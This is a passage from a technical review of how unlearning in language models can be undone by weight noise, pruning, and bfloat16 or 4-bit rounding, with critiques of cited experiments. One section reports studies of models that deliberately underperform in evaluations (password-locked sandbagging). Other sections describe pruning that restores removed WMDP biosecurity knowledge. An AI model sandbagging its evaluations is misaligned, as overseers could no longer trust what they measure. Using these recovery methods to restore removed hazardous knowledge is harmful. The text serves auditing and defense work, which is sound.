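from the slope alone, even if the total curvature is zero.

The formula overstates the gain when N is small. It gives 1.8 standard deviations for five draws and 3.0 for a hundred, while the true expected values are 1.2 and 2.5. The gain also grows very slowly with N, and even for a million draws the formula gives only 5.3. If the slope stayed constant, moving the same distance directly down the gradient would lower the loss by σ‖g‖√d. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is about 30,000 times the reduction from the best of a hundred random draws. This is one reason to expect relearning, which follows gradients, to be a far stronger attack than noise.

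The mean and the maximum measure different risks. Suppose nineteen of twenty draws leave the answer probability on the Montenegro questions at 0.05, and one raises it to 0.60. The mean is 0.08, so random noise would rarely recover her facts. The maximum matters more if an attacker can tell which draw is best. It is also weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it appears, because noise can raise the retrained model's answer probability on these questions too, and the best of its twenty draws will beat its own average. The auditor should therefore compare the two models' best draws, using the same number of seeds for each.

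Picking the best of many random perturbations can also improve models that have never undergone unlearning. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) drew Gaussian perturbations of pretrained language models, evaluated each perturbed model on a task, and combined the answers of the best ones by majority vote. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that each draw gets a noise level chosen at random from a fixed set and is scored by its average reward on a small set of examples. Gan and Isola found that larger pretrained models had a larger share of draws that outperformed the original on a given task. The draws that helped most with one task tended to hurt performance on others.

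*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) disputes the explanation for the gains, but not the gains themselves. It obtained the same improvement by adding a fixed random bias to the logits of a frozen model. On strong base models, ordinary random sampling with a majority vote did equally well. Whichever explanation is right, a higher score on the best of many random draws is not enough to show that a model was suppressing anything.

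The remedy is to choose the best noise draw on one half of the Montenegro questions and report its score on the other half. Its advantage should carry over if the noise disrupts a suppression mechanism common to all the questions, but will disappear if the noise just happened to favour particular answers.

Noise draws can also support a formal guarantee, but a very narrow one. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, state a theorem about what happens if someone moves the model a distance of at most η, in any direction, and then adds noise. With probability at least q, the resulting score is no higher than a certain percentile of the scores from noise around the unmoved model. That percentile is

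Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For q = 90% and η = σ, it is the 98.9th percentile. A thousand draws can give a rough estimate up to about the 99.9th, which covers moves of up to 1.8σ. At σ = 0.001 that is a distance of 0.0018, less than a thousandth of the 2.2 that separates the unlearned model from the original. In their own recovery test on an unlearned Mistral-7B, Zhang, Xia and colleagues searched for damaging perturbations instead of drawing them at random.

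### Evidence from models that hide their abilities

The most developed evidence on weight noise comes from models that hide abilities, not from unlearned ones. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) tried to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in an evaluation. They expected noise to make an ordinary model steadily worse. In a sandbagging model, they thought it might disrupt whatever holds performance down while leaving the underlying ability partly intact.

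Some of their models were password-locked, meaning that training had taught them to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. The team tried noise of varying strength and summarised the outcome as an improvement ratio:

improvement ratio = best accuracy under noise / accuracy without noise

Adding noise to the weights sometimes raised the accuracy of a sandbagging model, depending on the seed, and partly unlocked password-locked models. It tended to make ordinary models worse.

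The ratio is a poor measure, mainly because a low baseline inflates it. A ratio of 5 could mean a rise from 15% to 75% or from 1% to 5%. On WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%, a locked model that scored 8% would reach a ratio of 3.1 if noise merely damaged it until it guessed at random (the chance-level trap). Ordinary models have little room to rise. A model with 60% accuracy cannot exceed a ratio of 1.67 even with a perfect score.

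The numerator is also a selected maximum, the best accuracy at any noise level. Suppose a tester tries a hundred levels, and accuracy fluctuates by 3 percentage points between them with no real trend. The best of a hundred independent values will be about 7.5 points above the average. That alone produces a ratio of about 1.4 for a model with a 20% baseline and 1.1 for one with a 60% baseline. Selection could therefore easily explain a ratio of 1.3, though not a rise from 15% to 75%. The recovery fraction handles the first problem better because it uses the original model's score as its scale, but it still needs a fresh set of questions if the tester reports the result at the best noise level.

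*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) later found a much weaker effect in Cedar and Oak, two password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers added the noise through low-rank adapters, small add-on matrices that restrict it to a limited set of directions in each layer. They first confirmed that this method reproduced the earlier results on models prompted to underperform, where the improvement ratio was typically about 2. On Cedar and Oak, the ratio averaged only 1.094 on tasks where the models hid their abilities and 1.038 on tasks where they did not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the results for individual tasks overlapped so much that the researchers judged the method unreliable.

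They also found that the ratio was not specific to sandbagging. Across models and tasks, it had a correlation of 0.74 with how far performance had fallen from its level before the locking. The trend was the same whether or not the prompt contained the password. Noise also improved Oak on two tasks that its makers had not meant it to fail. Noise therefore seems to reveal that fine-tuning has left a model performing below its potential, whatever the reason. The same ambiguity arises in an unlearning audit when unlearning has damaged abilities that the developer meant to keep.

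Training was far more effective than noise at bringing out the hidden abilities. Fine-tuning on a single worked example of a task fully restored the sandbagging models' performance on it. In *fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, Fabien Roger, a co-author of the paper by Tice and colleagues, reports that noise was "surprisingly ineffective" in one experiment and that it usually makes a language model generate incorrect information as well.

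A more basic reason for caution in applying these results to unlearning is that a password-locked model must retain its abilities to use them when the password appears, whereas unlearning has no such requirement. Training a locked model therefore ensures that noise has something to uncover. IdkDPO probably comes closest to a lock, because it trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to an answer it may still be able to produce. GradDiff raises the loss on the answer without supplying a replacement, and could in principle damage the stored fact itself. Although noise can break a learned barrier in locked models, an auditor still has to establish whether unlearning has created such a barrier.

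### Noise in unlearned models

There is almost no published evidence on Gaussian weight noise as a test of unlearned language models. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) treats relearning and quantization as the representative forms of weight tampering in this field, and neither is random noise. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* uses Gaussian weight noise, but during training. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) measures how sensitive unlearned models are to noise in their activations, and tries to recover knowledge with targeted methods such as fine-tuning and optimised prompts.

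No published study seems to include a dose-response curve for weight noise on an unlearned language model along with utility measurements, several seeds and a retrained control. An auditor who runs the test today therefore has to get reference values from the controls.

The nearest comparison is a multilingual experiment that shifted activations instead of weights. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) translated TOFU from English into four other languages and made Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B forget 1% of its authors, mainly using DPO towards "I don't know" answers. A judge model scored written answers by whether each one and its reference answer imply each other. For Qwen trained on the English data, unlearning in English lowered the score on the forgotten authors from 93 to about 3.

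They then looked for a direction that represented the suppression. They went back to the model that knew all the authors and made it forget a different group, drawn from the retain set. At each layer, they averaged the difference between this auxiliary model's activations and those of the model before unlearning. This direction came from English questions about other authors, so it did not depend on the facts they were trying to recover. When they subtracted it at three consecutive layers while the unlearned Qwen model answered questions, the model regained more than half of its lost performance in English, as long as the layers were in the middle or later part of the network. Gemma regained about 90%.

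As a baseline, Xiang and colleagues replaced the fitted direction with random Gaussian vectors of the same length. These also raised the scores, but the increases were much smaller and less consistent. The researchers suggest that adding a large enough random vector partly dilutes the unlearning signal.

The difference is consistent with the geometry of weight noise, but in fewer dimensions. An activation in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 entries, so a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/60 with the fitted one. For English, each push was half as long as the activation, so a random push would typically move the activation along the fitted direction by less than 1% of the activation's length.

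The comparison somewhat favours the fitted direction. Xiang and colleagues tuned the strength of the push and the number of layers on the forget set itself, to estimate the worst-case leakage, and then used the same settings for the random vectors, which might have done better at another strength. Even so, an auditor has good reason not to read a flat noise curve as evidence of removal, because the same unlearned model that barely responded to random pushes recovered more than half of its lost performance when pushed in the fitted direction.

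## Pruning the smallest weights

Published results show much larger effects for pruning than for noise, but the pruning results conflict. In one experiment, zeroing a fifth of the weights restored almost everything an unlearned 8-billion-parameter model had forgotten. In another, pruning a 1-billion-parameter model recovered, at best, less than half of what it had forgotten.

### Magnitude pruning step by step

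The procedure has six steps:

1. Load the unlearned model and choose which weights to prune. The usual choice is the linear layers, which hold about 99% of a language model's weights, leaving out the input embedding and the final output layer.
2. Take the absolute value of every chosen weight.
3. Find the threshold below which the desired share of these values lies, say 10%.
4. Set every weight below the threshold to zero and leave the others alone.
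5. Measure answer probability and utility, then move on to the next sparsity.
6. Prune the original and retrained models to the same sparsities.

A weight pruned at 10% is also pruned at 20%, so the tester can continue from the model already pruned at 10%, whereas adding noise requires a clean copy each time. The smallest weights in the unlearned and original models differ slightly. If weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 and unlearning typically shifts each by 0.000025, it moves only about one weight in a thousand across the 20% threshold.

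In step 3, the tester can compute a separate threshold for each layer or a single global threshold for the whole model. Suppose two layers of equal size have weights with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01. At 20% sparsity, separate thresholds zero a fifth of the weights in each layer. A global threshold zeroes about 13% of the weights in the first layer and 27% in the second, because the second has more small weights.

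In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) zeroed half the weights of LLaMA-7B by magnitude, grouping the weights in three different ways, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The unpruned model scored 5.7. Perplexity rose to 17.3 with one threshold per layer, 13.4 with a separate threshold for the weights leading into each output of a layer, and 8.9 with a separate threshold for the weights leaving each input. Two audits could therefore both report "50% magnitude pruning" but have tested models damaged to very different degrees.

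Models also differ in how much pruning they can tolerate, so a sparsity that is mild for one can ruin another. When Sun and colleagues zeroed 10% of the weights in OPT-13B, an older language model from Meta, its perplexity rose from 10.1 to 14.5. At 20% it was about 9,000, and the model no longer worked. Pythia-12B was already badly damaged at 10%, while the LLaMA models tolerated far more pruning.

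### Wanda and SparseGPT

Magnitude pruning ignores the size of the input each weight multiplies. Suppose part of a layer computes 0.01·x₁ + 0.02·x₂, where x₁ is typically around 50 and x₂ around 1. Magnitude pruning removes the first weight, which contributes about 0.5 to the output, and keeps the second, which contributes about 0.02. Uneven inputs like these are normal in larger language models, where a few activations are about a hundred times the usual size.

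Wanda, the method that Sun and colleagues introduced, scores each weight by its size times the size of its input:

score of W_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

W_ij is the weight from input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖ is the Euclidean norm of the values that input j takes over some sample text, called calibration data. Sun and colleagues used 128 passages of web text. For each output, Wanda zeroes the lowest-scoring share of its incoming weights. It prunes the layers in order, recomputing the inputs after each one, so each layer's scores reflect the pruning of earlier layers. At 50% sparsity, LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 7.3 with Wanda and 17.3 with magnitude pruning.

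When *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) removes a weight, it also adjusts others in the same row to keep the layer's output on the calibration data as close as possible to what it was. This method removed 60% of the weights in the 175-billion-weight OPT model with little rise in perplexity. Magnitude pruning preserved that model's accuracy only up to 10% removal, and accuracy collapsed beyond 30%.

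Magnitude pruning is the natural starting point for an audit because it needs no data. Wanda is a useful second test, since it keeps the model working at higher sparsities, where magnitude pruning makes it hard to tell a failure to recover the forgotten knowledge from general damage. SparseGPT is a less clean perturbation because it uses data to fit the remaining weights to the unlearned model's outputs, so it may preserve the suppression that the auditor is trying to disturb. With Wanda or SparseGPT, the auditor should keep forget-set text out of the calibration data and report what the data contained.

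### Choosing the sparsities

A coarse grid of sparsities can miss the recovery. The first grid in the 1-billion-weight experiment left out 15% and 20%, and the peak appeared only after those were added. A sensible grid runs from 5% to 30% in steps of 2.5 percentage points, followed by 40% and 50%. That makes 13 sparsities, or 39 evaluations for the unlearned, original and retrained models, compared with 240 for the noise test described earlier.

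The 50% pruning level matters most for deployment. Scattered zeros save little computation on ordinary hardware, which still performs the multiplications by zero. Some Nvidia chips can run faster when two of every four consecutive weights are zero, and Sun and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6 times for matrix multiplications with this pattern. A company that prunes for speed therefore has a reason to go to 50% and little reason to stop at 20%. Recovery that occurs only around 20% is more relevant to an attacker, or to an auditor checking what the weights still contain.

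### Two small experiments on TOFU

In 2026, two people new to research tested pruning on models that had unlearned 10% of TOFU's invented authors. Both measured answer probability.

The first used Llama-3.1-8B and a global threshold. The original model had an answer probability of 0.992 and the retrained model 0.104. The table shows the answer probability at each sparsity, with the recovery fraction in brackets.

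| Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.028 | 0.187 (16%) | 0.979 (99%) | 0.938 (94%) |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.112 (3%) | 0.333 (27%) | 0.935 (94%) |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.124 (6%) | 0.963 (97%) | 0.940 (94%) |

With the strict recovery fraction, which is measured from the retrained model, the values in the 10% column drop to 9%, 1% and 2%, and the rest barely change. Pruning 10% of the weights therefore recovered very little, while pruning 30% recovered nearly everything for all three methods.

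Utility held up throughout. For GradDiff it rose from 0.465 before pruning to 0.637 at 20% sparsity, close to the retrained model's 0.648. Pruning therefore seems to have repaired general damage from unlearning as well as restoring the forgotten answers. General repair alone can't explain the restored answers, though, because the retrained model had no such damage and still scored only 0.104 on them.

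Predictable phrasing can't explain scores this high either. Suppose an answer has 30 tokens and their average probability, by TOFU's geometric mean, is 0.979. No token can then have a probability below 0.979³⁰, or about 0.53, even if the model is certain of the other 29. So the tokens that state the fact must be likely too. If the figures are right, the GradDiff and RMU models would probably write out many of the forgotten facts at 20% sparsity.

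All three models score within 0.005 of each other at 30%. This may be because pruning removed all the effects of unlearning, leaving only a pruned copy of the original. If so, the original model pruned to 30% should also score about 0.94, but the author did not report that control.

The figures need replication before anyone relies on them. The author unlearned only one model per method. As mentioned earlier, the write-up also misstates the size of TOFU and carries a forum's automated rejection notice.

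The second experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and ready-made unlearned models from Dorna and colleagues. The original model scored 0.881 and the retrained model 0.116. The NPO model recovered most at 20% sparsity, closing 42% of the gap to the original. SimNPO and IdkDPO never recovered more than 3% at any sparsity that left the model working. At 50% sparsity and above, pruning destroyed utility for every method.

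The author also read the pruned NPO model's free answers to 20 forget-set questions and found none of the forgotten names, book titles or awards. This fits the 42% recovery, which takes the NPO model from 0.209 to about 0.49. A 30-token answer can reach that level with the facts still missing. If 25 tokens of routine phrasing have a probability of 0.95 each and five tokens of fact have 0.02 each, the geometric mean is 0.50. But 20 questions is a small sample. Even if the model could write out the facts for 14% of all forget-set questions, a random sample of 20 would include none of those questions about one time in twenty.

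The second project repeated no runs, and it has other weaknesses. Its author discarded a result only if utility had fallen to 0.01 or below, a far looser floor than the 80% of original utility suggested earlier. The NPO model also had not forgotten completely, since it began well above the retrained model's 0.116. Most importantly, only NPO was tested at 15% and 20% sparsity, so the low figures for SimNPO and IdkDPO do not cover the sparsity at which NPO peaked.

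### Why the two experiments might disagree

SimNPO is the only method that both experiments tested, so the direct conflict is narrower than the headline results suggest. At 10% sparsity, recovery was about 3% in the large model and no more than 3% in the small one. At 30%, it rose to 94% in the large model but was still no more than 3% in the small one. The small-model experiment excluded GradDiff because it made the model forget almost nothing, and RMU because it either failed to make the model forget or made it incoherent. Differences between methods therefore explain much of the overall contrast, but not the conflicting SimNPO results at 30%.

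Model size is a plausible reason for that result. Frantar and Alistarh found that larger models lose less accuracy at the same sparsity. In a small model, the sparsity needed to break the suppression may also damage the stored facts, cancelling out the recovery. The NPO curve fits this account, because recovery peaks at 20% and then falls. Pruning the original 1-billion-weight model would show how well its memory of the authors survives. If its own answer probability dropped to 0.1 at 30% sparsity, an unlearned copy could hardly do better, and we could not tell from the 3% whether the unlearned model had forgotten.

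The learning rate may matter too. Dorna and colleagues unlearned their small SimNPO, NPO and IdkDPO models at learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005. They ran their 4-bit rounding tests only on models from the bottom of that range, because rounding undoes unlearning most effectively there. The same could be true of pruning, and the result would then depend on which of these models is tested. The two SimNPO models may also differ in other training settings or in how the tester set the pruning threshold.

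The score is an unlikely cause, since both authors computed answer probability the same way. But it does affect how serious the two results look, because only the second author read any answers.

A small experiment could settle most of this by applying SimNPO with identical settings to the 1-, 3- and 8-billion-weight Llama models, pruning each on the fine grid together with its original and retrained versions, and repeating everything with a few training seeds. If recovery grew steadily with model size, the likely explanation would be damage in small models, but if it followed the learning rate instead, the likely explanation would be the size of the update.

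### Sparsity-Aware Unlearning: what its scores show

*Sparsity-Aware Unlearning for Large Language Models*, from February 2026, is a larger study of the same problem. In its opening example, taken from TOFU, an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B gives a wrong name when asked for the full name of an author born in Baghdad on June 4, 1934. After pruning, the model correctly answers "Jad Ambrose Al-Shamary". In at least this case, the fact returned in a written answer.

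The paper then plots an aggregate score against sparsity, from 0% to 80%, for three unlearning methods (NPO, SatImp and UNDIAL) under magnitude pruning, SparseGPT and Wanda. SatImp gives more weight in the loss to examples that are important or not yet sufficiently forgotten. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own predictions after lowering the scores of the tokens it should forget. The aggregate score declines with sparsity in every case, which the paper interprets as a loss of forgetting.

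The aggregate alone can't support that interpretation, because it is the harmonic mean of a utility score and a forgetting score and falls if either one does. The paper calls the forgetting score "memorization", following Dorna and colleagues, who compute it by subtracting each of four measures of knowledge from 1 and taking the harmonic mean of the results. Despite the name, a higher score means the model shows less knowledge of the forgotten authors. The original model scores 0.06 and the retrained model 0.72.

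Magnitude pruning raises NPO's forgetting score from 0.74 to 0.79, which means the model forgot more, but the paper misreads the increase as a sign that the model retains knowledge it should have forgotten. NPO's aggregate score fell from 0.57 to 0.45 because utility fell from 0.47 to 0.31. Had utility stayed the same, the aggregate would have risen slightly, to 0.59.

Each cell of the table gives the forgetting score and then the utility score for Llama-3.1-8B after it had unlearned 10% of the authors. All the pruned models are at 50% sparsity.

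| Method | Unpruned | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.42 / 0.56 | 0.54 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.46 |
| NPO | 0.74 / 0.47 | 0.79 / 0.31 | 0.76 / 0.37 | 0.76 / 0.38 |
| SatImp | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.66 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.58 | 0.64 / 0.60 |
| UNDIAL | 0.52 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.28 | 0.45 / 0.71 | 0.44 / 0.71 |

GradDiff showed the clearest recovery. Under magnitude pruning, its forgetting score moved 31% of the way back to the original model's, while utility hardly changed. UNDIAL recovered by about 15% under SparseGPT and 17% under Wanda. NPO and SatImp showed no recovery, only lower utility. The paper's curves omit GradDiff, the method for which the claim holds best.

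The other results for this model show the same pattern. The aggregate fell in all 36 combinations of four unlearning methods, three forget-set sizes and three pruning methods, but the forgetting score fell in only 16. One of those 16 is an NPO model that had unlearned 1% of the authors. Pruning it with Wanda moved its forgetting score a quarter of the way back to the original model's. Damage can't explain that change, because the model's utility rose from 0.61 to 0.70.

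Magnitude pruning at 50% usually breaks smaller models. Nearly every pruned Llama-3.2-1B had a utility of about 0.01 and a forgetting score of about 0.96, much higher than the retrained model's. A broken model can't answer questions about anyone, so it appears to have forgotten perfectly. The one clear exception is an NPO model with a utility of 0.68, but its three scores are identical to those listed for an unpruned SatImp model, which suggests a copying error. The same small model also collapsed in the beginner's experiment.

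### Stronger evidence from WMDP and MUSE

The paper's tests on the other two benchmarks make a better case, because they report forgetting and general ability separately. The WMDP test applied 50% magnitude pruning to unlearned versions of Zephyr. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions rose for all four methods:

| Method | Unlearned | After pruning | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 25% | 35% | 26% |
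| NPO | 27% | 35% | 22% |
| UNDIAL | 35% | 45% | 34% |
| SatImp | 26% | 33% | 18% |

The chance-level trap does not apply here, because the unlearned models already scored 25% or more. Sampling error is also an unlikely explanation, since the test has about 1,300 questions and the smallest rise is seven points. The models improved on the forgotten subject even though their accuracy on the general test MMLU fell by six to eight points. These fractions may understate the recovery, because pruning would probably lower the original model's 64% as well. However, the scores come from multiple-choice questions, which can exaggerate how much usable knowledge has returned.

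On the MUSE news articles, pruning also brought back some of the forgotten text. The score for reciting the articles rose from 0.32 to 0.44 for GradDiff and from 0.29 to 0.38 for NPO, closing 46% and 31% of the gap to the original model's score of 0.58. The retrained model scores 0.20. The pruned models' knowledge of the retain set fell, which again rules out a general improvement.

Together, the results support a more modest claim than the paper makes. Pruning to 50% often restores between a fifth and a half of what a model had forgotten on WMDP and MUSE. On TOFU the effect depends on the unlearning method and is often absent. None of these results comes close to the 94% to 99% in the beginner's experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, although the scores and sparsities differ, so the results are hard to compare directly.

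### An explanation for a different order of events

The paper attributes the problem to reduced capacity. Unlearning normally spreads its changes over all the weights, but in a pruned model half of them may be fixed at zero. The same amount of forgetting then requires larger changes to the remaining weights, and the result is either incomplete forgetting or a damaged model.

To formalise this, the paper uses Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a weight affects the model's predictions, here on the forget set. For a small change Δθ_i to each weight, the resulting change in the predictions is approximately

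½ Σ F_i · Δθ_i²

where F_i is the Fisher information of weight i. Pruned weights can't change, so their terms disappear from the sum. The paper defines the loss of capacity as their share of the total Fisher information, but does not report measuring it.

This argument applies to a developer who prunes first and unlearns afterwards. In the Baghdad example, the model had already unlearned the author before pruning and was not trained again, so limits on what training could change can't explain why zeroing the smallest weights undid the unlearning. One possibility is that unlearning makes many of its changes in those same small weights.

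The paper switches between pruning before unlearning and pruning after it. Its formal problem is how to make a sparse model forget, but its discussion of the TOFU results describes pruning models that have already unlearned.

### The proposed remedy

Sparsity-Aware Unlearning (SAU), the paper's remedy, trains the model after pruning. It first computes a saliency S_i for each weight, which is the average squared gradient of the loss on the forget set. Within each layer, it then selects the 30% of surviving weights with the highest saliency and updates only those, using the same kind of loss as GradDiff. Finally, it multiplies each selected weight's gradient by

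1 + α · (S_i / total saliency of surviving weights) · total saliency of pruned weights

with α = 0.1. This factor is supposed to make the important surviving weights compensate for those lost to pruning.

SAU improved most scores. On WMDP it reversed roughly half of the recovery, lowering biosecurity accuracy from 35% to 29% for GradDiff and from 35% to 31% for NPO, while MMLU rose by three to seven points across the four methods. On TOFU with magnitude pruning, it raised GradDiff's forgetting score from 0.42 to 0.48, compared with 0.58 before pruning. NPO had shown no recovery there, and its gain came from utility. The improvements were smaller with Wanda, and the aggregate on Llama-3.1-8B fell in 5 of 12 cases.

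It is unclear how much of this is due to SAU's design. If the models in the comparison received no training after pruning, as the discussion of the TOFU results implies, SAU had the advantage of extra training on both the forget and retain sets. Training the pruned model with ordinary GradDiff for the same number of steps might work just as well.

The compensating factor is especially doubtful. In a model with 8 billion weights, a gradient of length 10 has an average squared entry of about 0.00000001. If the pruned and surviving weights have equal total saliency, the factor increases a typical weight's gradient by about one part in a billion. Even a large factor would have little effect, because the experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Multiplying the gradient by a constant multiplies the estimate by the same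 constant, so the constant cancels.

The paper nevertheless attributes an average improvement of 8.5% in the aggregate score to this factor. It does not report repeated runs, so the improvement could come from ordinary variation between training runs. It could also come from a difference between the code and the published formula. The restriction to 30% of the weights does not have this problem, because AdamW cannot cancel a gradient of zero in the same way. That restriction is therefore the better part of SAU for a developer to test first, on its own.

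### Forgotten text under Wanda pruning

A later result for NPO on MUSE suggests that pruning to high sparsity recovers forgotten text, but it lacks the controls to confirm this. *TRACE* (2026) applied Wanda to an unlearned LLaMA-2-7B and measured the model's perplexity on the forgotten text. The last column gives the reciprocal of each perplexity, which is the average probability per token.

| Sparsity | Perplexity on forgotten text | Average token probability |
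|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.07 | 6% |
| 10% | 17.50 | 6% |
| 30% | 13.58 | 7% |
| 50% | 5.07 | 20% |

Pruning normally raises perplexity. Sun and colleagues found that pruning 50% of the weights with Wanda raised the ordinary LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.1 to 6.4. Simple damage therefore doesn't explain a fall from 16.07 to 5.07, and *TRACE* concludes that aggressive pruning compromises the unlearning.

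The fall in perplexity still doesn't establish that the model retains information from the articles. Unlearning had made their text unusually improbable, and pruning may only have made it as probable as any other news story. The Wikipedia figures suggest that a perplexity of about 5 can be normal for this model on general text, though the comparison is rough because the texts differ. Pruning the retrained model in the same way would provide a reference. If its perplexity on these articles were also about 5, pruning would have reversed the drop in probability caused by unlearning without recovering any of the articles' contents. If its perplexity were much higher, that would mean the information had survived unlearning.

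## Why pruning small weights can remove an unlearning update

Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, so it could undo the forgetting if most of the changes from unlearning are in those weights.

### The surviving update and the lost weights

Since θ_u = θ_o + Δ, the pruned model differs from the original by

M ⊙ θ_u − θ_o = M ⊙ Δ − (1 − M) ⊙ θ_o

M ⊙ Δ is the surviving update, the changes unlearning made to the weights that pruning kept. (1 − M) ⊙ θ_o contains the original values of the weights that pruning set to zero. The answers can return in this way only if the surviving update becomes too weak to suppress them and losing the original values does little harm.

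The share of the update's squared length that pruning removes is

R = ‖(1 − M) ⊙ Δ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

Suppose a model has five weights and the tester prunes the two smallest:

| Original | Update | Unlearned | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0400 | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| −0.0250 | 0.0001 | −0.0249 | −0.0249 |
| 0.0120 | −0.0001 | 0.0119 | 0.0119 |
| 0.0010 | 0.0004 | 0.0014 | 0 |
| −0.0006 | −0.0003 | −0.0009 | 0 |

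In units of 0.00000001, the squared changes are 0, 1, 1, 16 and 9, which add up to 27. Pruning removes 25 of the 27, so R is 93%. If unlearning had applied the same changes to the weights in reverse order, with the biggest changes on the largest weights, R would be only 4%.

Pruning removed most of the update but left the model more than twice as far from the original (0.0012 instead of 0.0005), because it also deleted two original values. The imbalance is much larger in a real model. In the earlier example with 8 billion weights, pruning a fifth of them moved the model by about 117, while the whole unlearning update had a length of 2.2. The effect of pruning on the model's answers depends on how strongly the update and the lost weights each influence them.

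A short update can affect a model's outputs more than a much longer change to its weights. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) compared fine-tuning updates with random weight changes of the same length. DPO updates in released models changed the output probabilities 378 to 22,570 times as much as random changes did, while updates from ordinary supervised fine-tuning changed them only five to six times as much. For small changes, the effect grows with the square of the length, so a random change 53 times as long as the update (117 against 2.2) has about 2,800 times the effect of a random change of the update's own length. A DPO update near the top of the DPO range would still have a larger effect. Shiromani did not measure unlearning updates, and pruning the smallest weights is not a random change, but the comparison shows how removing a fifth of a model's weights could do little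 damage even though removing a tiny update changes its outputs substantially.

### Measuring the overlap

The Llama-3.1-8B experiment, whose figures still need replication, also measured whether the weights that unlearning changed most were concentrated among small weights. The overlap ratio is the share of the most-changed weights that were among the smallest 10% in absolute value, divided by 10%. A ratio of 1 means no concentration in small weights, and the maximum is 10.

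| Weight matrices | GradDiff | SimNPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP down-projection | 7.6 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| MLP gate and up-projections | 5.8 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| Attention query, key and value | 2.9 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Attention output | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.1 |

A language model's MLP blocks process each token separately, and the last matrix in each block is the down-projection. Of the down-projection weights that GradDiff changed most, 76% were among the smallest tenth.

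These ratios include only the most-changed weights and count each one equally, however much it changed, so they are not values of R. The write-up doesn't give the cutoff for "most changed".

Overlap also does not predict the pruning curves. RMU had the least overlap but recovered 97% at 20% sparsity, while SimNPO had at least about twice as much overlap and recovered only 27%. GradDiff recovered 16% at 10% sparsity, which seems low if pruning had removed three quarters of its largest changes in some matrices.

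GradDiff's figure is low partly because the score measures probability. Answer probability falls exponentially as the loss rises, so a large drop in loss can raise the probability only slightly when it starts near zero. If we treat each average probability as coming from a single answer, 10% pruning lowered GradDiff's loss per token from 3.6 to 1.7, about 53% of the way to the original model's loss. The same calculation gives 23% for RMU and 10% for SimNPO. This puts GradDiff and RMU in the order their overlap predicts, but SimNPO still recovers less than its overlap predicts.

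The size of the changes may explain SimNPO's result under pruning. On average, SimNPO changed the weights about twice as much as GradDiff and three to four times as much as RMU. The author suggests that more of its update therefore remained in the weights that pruning kept. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

### How bfloat16 can confine an update to small weights

One possible cause of the overlap is the number format used in training. A bfloat16 number has eight significant bits, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the weight's magnitude. The gap is about 0.00012 for weights near 0.02 and 0.0000076 for weights near 0.001.

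If training stores the weights only in this format, it rounds each weight to the nearest permitted value after every step, so a step smaller than half the gap between permitted values has no effect. Suppose each step is 0.00001, a typical learning rate for unlearning. That is enough to change a weight of 0.001, but a weight of 0.02 would need a step of about 0.00006. Because rounding undoes each step, a hundred upward steps leave that weight at 0.02 instead of raising it to 0.021.

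The usual remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in 32-bit precision and round only the copy used for computation. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains that small steps then accumulate in the master copy until they are large enough to change the rounded value.

*Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026), a study of robot-control models, calculates that a step of 0.00001 cannot change any bfloat16 weight larger than about 0.004. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) gives an average size of about 0.009 for MLP weights in selected layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When Shiromani fine-tuned a small Qwen model at a learning rate of 0.000005 without a master copy, about 90% of the weights never moved, and those that did were small, as expected.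 With a master copy, the changes were not concentrated in small weights.

### Tests on unlearned models

There is now direct evidence of the link to unlearning. In *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, Yuan and Yuan (2026) examined seven public unlearning codebases and found that five train without a master copy by default on a single GPU. One of the five, Dorna and colleagues' OpenUnlearning, does keep a master copy when it runs on several GPUs with its standard launcher. The same unlearning settings can therefore produce a more fragile model on one machine than on another. In single-GPU runs with Llama and Qwen models, 88% to 95% of the weights did not change.

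To isolate the cause, Yuan and Yuan changed only the rounding. Stochastic rounding moves a number up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so small changes are preserved on average. Yuan and Yuan used NPO to unlearn the MUSE news articles from Llama-2-7B, with three seeds and early stopping to avoid excessive forgetting. Compressing the models to a 4-bit format then raised the score for reciting the articles by 24.9 percentage points with ordinary rounding, but by only 2.1 with stochastic rounding.

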